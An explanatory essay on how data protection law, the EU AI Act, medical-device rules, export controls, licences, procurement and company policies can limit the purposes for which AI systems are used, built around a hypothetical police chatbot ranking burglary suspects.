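Suppose a police force in a European Union country licenses a general chatbot to draft letters and summarise reports. A year later, its detectives upload the files on a series of burglaries and ask the chatbot to rank the people named in them by how likely each is to be the burglar. The maker never advertised the chatbot for this.

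### Purpose limitation in data protection law

Purpose limitation is the legal principle that an organisation may not take data it collected for one purpose and use it for an incompatible one. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must state a specific purpose when it collects personal data. If it later wants to use the data for something else, it can ask for consent or rely on a law about matters such as national security or criminal investigations, according to Bird & Bird's *Lawfulness of processing and further processing*. Otherwise it must apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4). Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 6* lists the five factors to consider:

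- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which the organisation collected the data
- the nature of the data
- the consequences for the people concerned
- the safeguards in place

For example, a hotel that records guests' arrival times for billing might want to sell the records to a company that trains crime-prediction software. The two purposes have almost nothing in common, guests would not expect the sale, and a wrong prediction could hurt them. The sale would probably fail the test even if the hotel encrypted the records. But the hotel could tell the authorities about a guest it suspected of burglary. The GDPR's preamble, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, treats such reports as a legitimate interest unless a duty of secrecy forbids them.

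The detectives come under a separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive. It lets police reuse data for another policing purpose if the law authorises this and the use is necessary and proportionate. In the burglary case they hardly need that permission, because they compiled the files to find the burglar and the ranking has the same purpose. Purpose limitation applies to the data, so it doesn't matter that the force bought the chatbot to write letters. Purpose limitation would matter more if the detectives wanted to add records from a school or a clinic.

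Britain has made the test easier to pass for many public purposes. A 2025 Act added an article to its version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The article keeps the five factors but lists new purposes that automatically count as compatible, including uses that are necessary to fight crime and that legislation authorises. Ministers can add to this list with Parliament's approval. But if people gave their data by consent, an organisation usually needs fresh consent to use it for a new purpose, unless it cannot reasonably be expected to get that consent and one of certain listed grounds applies.

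An organisation can limit data to a purpose without predicting what a model will find in it. A hospital can't know which pattern in its records will matter, but it can promise to use any pattern to treat patients and not to price their insurance. Some critics think purpose limitation is obsolete, because machine learning finds patterns that nobody anticipated when they collected the data. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes the EU's decision to keep the principle anyway as a political choice in favour of privacy. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, showed that such systems could use much less data than they do, which is a better defence of collecting less data than of fixing its purpose in advance.

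### Extending the principle to trained models

The GDPR's purpose limitation applies only to personal data, so an organisation can escape it by making the data anonymous. A trained model may also contain no personal data. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that trains a model to detect psychiatric illness from voice recordings that patients volunteered for research. If the model is anonymous, the hospital could sell it to an insurer, which could run it on calls from applicants. Data protection law would apply again once the insurer assessed a particular caller, but applicants who refused consent might not get a policy.

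Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also call the existing principle "rather toothless" for personal data. The organisation that wants to reuse the data decides for itself whether the new use is compatible with the original purpose, and it can skip this test if it has consent. After several companies have passed the data on, the original purpose may be impossible to trace.

One proposal would let developers train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. A developer would first have to establish those purposes, even for anonymous data from elsewhere. It would then assess what else people could do with the model, including uses it did not intend. If any of these were high-risk, it would have to enter the model in a public register. Releasing such a model openly would require a regulator's permission. The regulator could instead require "hosted access",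 under which others use the model through the developer's own servers.

This scheme is hard to apply to a general chatbot, because developers train chatbots largely on text that people wrote for many different reasons, so there is no single original purpose to respect. The maker could hardly train the chatbot at all if it had to respect every writer's purpose. If it could instead declare the purpose to be "general assistance", that would arguably cover ranking suspects. The register would be more useful, because the maker would have to consider police uses before release and state publicly whether they were compatible with the model's purpose.

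The proposal could also block valuable discoveries. A model that detects depression from speech might turn out to detect Parkinson's disease too, but the hospital could use it for that only if it had worded the purpose broadly enough. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give the example of "medical care", which would allow the second diagnosis and still exclude the insurer. They argue that such limits help research, because patients are more willing to share data if they trust that it will stay in medicine. This is plausible, but they have not measured the effect.

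The proposal applies the same rule to open-weight models. Developers could still publish them, but others could use them only for the stated purpose. This is the weakest part of the proposal, since a developer can't see what people do with a downloaded copy. Offering only hosted access would solve that problem, but the model would no longer be open.

### Changed purposes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems, and its strictest duties depend on a system's purpose. It distinguishes a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from a deployer, which uses one in its work. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. If a system's intended purpose includes one of these uses, its provider must manage risks, document the system, arrange for human oversight and check that the system complies before it goes on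 the market.

DLA Piper (2026) argues that users, not providers, set the purpose of a general-purpose system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place more responsibility on providers. They treat a system as also intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertising or examples promote it. The guidelines won't be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

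The European Commission's web page *Law Enforcement* gives examples of police uses of AI, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains where the Act's ban on predicting crime begins. Together they suggest these classifications for the police chatbot.

| What the police use the chatbot for | Status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Answering general questions on the force's website, or planning shifts | Not high-risk |
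| Mapping where burglaries are likely, without profiling anyone | Not high-risk |
| Picking out possible suspects from witness descriptions and other personal data | High-risk |
| Predicting that someone will offend, based only on a profile or personality traits | Banned |

The burglary ranking is almost certainly high-risk. Having a detective check every name would not change this, because the European Commission says in the draft that human involvement doesn't alter a system's purpose. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. The Commission does not count ordinary number-plate readers as high-risk, because they look for vehicles. These duties might therefore not apply to a network like Flock's, although the Commission warns that police could use the data to reconstruct people's journeys.

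If the maker had clearly excluded police uses, the chatbot was not high-risk when the force licensed it. By giving it a high-risk purpose, the force replaces the maker as the provider of that particular system under Article 25 and takes on a provider's duties. Under the July 2026 amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the maker must still supply technical documentation, warn of known failures and give access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

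This gives an exclusion in a usage policy legal effect. The police force would need to document a model it did not train, without any right to the maker's help, and few forces could do that. If the maker had excluded nothing, the draft guidelines suggest the maker would have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start. Either way, one of them must meet the duties before the ranking is lawful. But providers of police systems of this kind assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve it, which weakens the safeguard.

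According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes the provider of the new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A police force that retrained the chatbot would almost never use that much, but it could become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the chatbot's purpose, even without changing any code.

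A lawyer quoted by CEE Legal Matters called the provisions a "massive time bomb" because a company could become a provider without realising it if an employee used a chatbot to screen job applications. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) compares two employers. One builds a recruiting tool on a general chatbot to filter and rank applicants, and clearly becomes a provider. The other gives the chatbot to all its staff, and some personnel staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. CERRE, a think tank whose members include Microsoft and Apple, considers the second case unclear and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers.

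The same doubt would arise if a detective asked only for a summary of each file. It is much weaker for a ranking of suspects, because the police know they are producing one and it could lead to an arrest. Regulators could reasonably set the threshold at output that evaluates people for a decision about them, and tell employers how to keep casual use below it. An AI agent with access to police records is a harder case, because it might start comparing suspects on its own while carrying out a broader task. CERRE notes that Article 25 is badly suited to a purpose that nobody chose.

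None of these high-risk duties applied yet in December 2026. The Commission's draft gives a postponed start date of 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses. Systems already on the market that are meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. A police force that adopted such a chatbot early could therefore have years to get used to it before having to comply.

If an intelligence agency used the chatbot to rank suspected spies, the Act's exclusion for military and national security systems would apply. If the agency then lent the system to the burglary detectives, the exclusion would end, because under the Act's preamble an excluded system comes within scope when someone uses it for policing. The exclusion reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. Governments can defend it on that ground, but it puts many of the uses that caused the disputes of 2026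 outside the Act's protection.

### The maker's conduct in medical-device law

A maker can rule out a use in writing and then help customers ignore the restriction. American medical-device law guards against this by letting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consider the company's conduct as well as the label. A company generally must give the FDA at least 90 days' notice before making a major change to the intended use of a device already on sale, along with evidence that the device is suitable for the new use.

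Under a similar rule for chatbots, the maker would be responsible if its sales staff had shown police forces how to rank suspects with the product, or if its engineers had retrained the model to stop refusing such requests. Usage statistics showing that detectives were ranking suspects would not be enough on their own. The rule would also have worked for Amazon's early dealings with the police, because a regulator could have considered its recommendation of Rekognition for body-camera footage even after Amazon had deleted the recommendation.

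The case against rigid purposes is also strongest in medicine. Doctors often use approved products for purposes the regulator never approved, and for some patients, such as children with rare diseases, this may be the best treatment available. If every new use needed permission, patients would have to wait for a company to pay for trials that might never be profitable. American law therefore lets doctors use a device in a new way but restricts the company's promotion of that use until it produces supporting evidence.

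This compromise would help with many uses of chatbots, but it would work poorly for the police. A doctor owes a duty to the patient, who can usually refuse the treatment. A detective has no such relationship with the people in the file, who don't know that a chatbot is ranking them. That is a good reason to give police less freedom to experiment than doctors.

Makers might also avoid learning how customers use their products if that knowledge could be used against them. The American rule gives them less reason to do so, because knowledge alone is not enough to prove intent, and makers cannot easily hide their advertising or product design.

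### Export controls on surveillance tools

Export controls can stop a sale before the customer has the product. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, a company needs a licence to export surveillance technology that isn't on the list of controlled items if the authorities tell it that the buyer may intend to use the technology for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the company discovers this through its own checks, it must tell the authorities, who decide whether it needs a licence.

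The rule would not affect the burglary case, because the police force and the chatbot are both in the EU. Even if a foreign police force bought the chatbot to rank dissidents, the rule would probably not apply. It covers items "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people through their data and communications, and a general chatbot is not designed for that. A version adapted to search intercepted messages might qualify. Export law therefore has the same difficulty with general-purpose products as the AI Act, but it has no provision like Article 25 to cover a later change of purpose.

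The United States has sometimes avoided the problem by restricting the customer instead of the product. In October 2019, it put police bodies in Xinjiang on a trade blacklist, along with Chinese companies including Hikvision and SenseTime, because of the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. American companies then needed a licence to supply them with even ordinary components.

Export controls have limited reach because buyers can often find another supplier, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Mali's surveillance system, for example, ended up running on models other than Claude. The controls are useful for what a download doesn't provide, such as specialised hardware, engineers and continuing support. They also make a company ask who its customer is before it delivers, when the company has the most influence.

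### Licences that restrict use

The developer of an open-weight model can attach conditions to its licence. The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, forbids law-enforcement uses such as predicting that someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must impose the same restrictions on the next user, so in principle they apply to every later user.

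In practice, restrictive licence clauses often disappear. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences across 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and 140,000 software projects on GitHub, where programmers publish code. In 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, the application's developer removed restrictive clauses by releasing the result under a permissive licence.

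That is a large share, but it doesn't measure how often bans on police use are dropped, because restrictive clauses can also include conditions such as a ban on commercial use or a duty to share modifications. The figure also doesn't show that anyone later broke the original terms. Most developers who dropped a clause were probably careless, because people who publish code habitually choose a standard permissive licence.

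A company could defeat the restriction in the police case just by being careless. Suppose a small company builds case-management software on an open-weight model whose licence bans the ranking of suspects, and publishes the software under a permissive licence. The detectives would read the software's licence, find no ban and start ranking suspects. The model's developer might still have a claim against the company, but it would first have to find out about the ranking.

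Better tools could prevent many of these mistakes. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype program that encodes almost 200 licence clauses and can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. If GitHub ran such a check when someone published a project, the small company would learn of the ban before its customers did. But a user who wanted to break the terms could ignore the warning, and courts may not enforce every condition. Licences rely largely on copyright to be enforceable, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects a model's parameters.

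Some programmers object to these licences on principle, because open-source software by definition allows any use. They also fear that developers will each add their own bans until nobody can lawfully combine two models. A few standard licences with identical wording would address this practical concern, but not the objection that developers should have no say over what users do.

### Public procurement and legislation

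When a government buys a product, it can limit the product's purpose or remove the maker's limits. In March 2026, soon after the Anthropic dispute, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for American federal agencies, proposed removing them. The draft clause in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was meant for all its AI contracts. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* explains that suppliers would have had to give the government an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms.

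Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-employee company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that the maker of the underlying model complied with the whole clause, even though it had bought access to the model on standard terms it could not negotiate. If those terms banned some lawful use, they would have conflicted with the company's government contract.

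GSA published a revised version on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revision drew back from the sweeping licence. The revision also requires the government to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix its failings before ending a contract over them. The new clause concentrates on protecting government data. It was still a proposal on 20 July, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described the changes.

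If the burglary detectives worked for an American federal agency, the March draft would have let them rank suspects whenever the law allowed it, even if the maker's policy prohibited it. Under the June version, the maker would have a better chance of keeping its ban. The government's best argument for the March wording was that an agency should not have to study every supplier's policy, or lose a tool because a supplier rewrote its policy. A clause that fixed the supplier's terms for the length of the contract would solve that problem and keep those terms in force.

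Public buyers can also use procurement to tie a product to a purpose. Since 2018, Oakland, California, has required city departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology for a purpose it has not already approved. The rule applies to equipment the city already owns, so the council must vote even on a new use that costs nothing, which would usually go ahead without a vote. It would have covered an upgrade like Flock's free TALON network. The police chatbot might be exempt as ordinary office software, unless the city decided that it became surveillance technology once detectives used it to analyse suspects.

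Waiting for such a vote could delay a search for a kidnapped child. An emergency exception, followed by a report to the council, would deal with most of these cases. A harder problem is that a city can bind only its own departments, and the next city may have no such rule.

Legislation could cover everyone. In April 2024, the US House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 without the Senate passing it. The protection would have applied whichever AI model an agency used, including an open-weight one, because the bill restricted agencies rather than products. It would not have stopped the detectives from ranking people using files they already had.

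A similar law on autonomous weapons could turn the limits in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy, into rules that only Congress could change. Critics of such laws warn that the technology changes faster than legislation, so a definition written this year might ban a useful defence or miss a new danger. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring human control over decisions to kill rather than listing technologies, and by setting a date to review the law.

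### Company reviews, notice and suspension

AI companies could adopt some limits without legislation. For example, they could let outsiders review any loosening of a usage policy before it takes effect. The company would send the reviewers the old and new wording, its reasons and any uses it already knew about, and the reviewers would publish an opinion. If OpenAI had done this in January 2024, a reviewer would very likely have noticed that the military ban was missing from the new wording.

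Axon's ethics board is the best-known test of this idea, and the result was mixed. The board could not stop the company from announcing a plan for armed drones, though its opposition could not be ignored quietly. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers, the company's electric stun weapons. Within weeks, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for use in schools. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project.

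A company could give reviewers more power by promising in its contracts not to loosen its rules without their approval. It would probably resist, because its directors, unlike the reviewers, answer to shareholders for the business. If the company instead had to delay the change and publish the reviewers' objections, the directors would still make the decision but would find it harder to dismiss good advice.

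Notice periods are easier to adopt. The month or so that OpenAI and Anthropic allowed for their latest usage policies is enough for a business to adjust its software. It is less useful to people the product will be used on, such as the burglary suspects, who have no account with the maker and would never get its email. A longer period for changes that affect policing or surveillance, with a public notice, would give campaigners and legislators time to respond. A company sometimes has to tighten a rule within hours to stop an attack, but an emergency rarely requires it to loosen one.

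A right to suspend service lets a company act when a customer breaks the rules. If the maker of the police chatbot discovered the ranking, it could close the account, but the force would also lose the use of the chatbot for letters and summaries, perhaps in the middle of an investigation. A better contract would let the maker block the forbidden use first, give the force written notice and a short time to respond, and cut off the rest only if the ranking continued. Microsoft did something similar in 2025 when it cut off some of its services to the Israeli military.

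A right to suspend service might also lead governments to buy elsewhere. The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's ability to change Claude as a risk to the Pentagon, and a government might see a right to suspend the same way. A company could reduce that risk by listing in advance the violations that would lead to suspension and letting an independent arbitrator hear urgent disputes. But it can act only on violations it knows about, and it may never learn about a ranking that detectives produce on their own computers or through a reseller.
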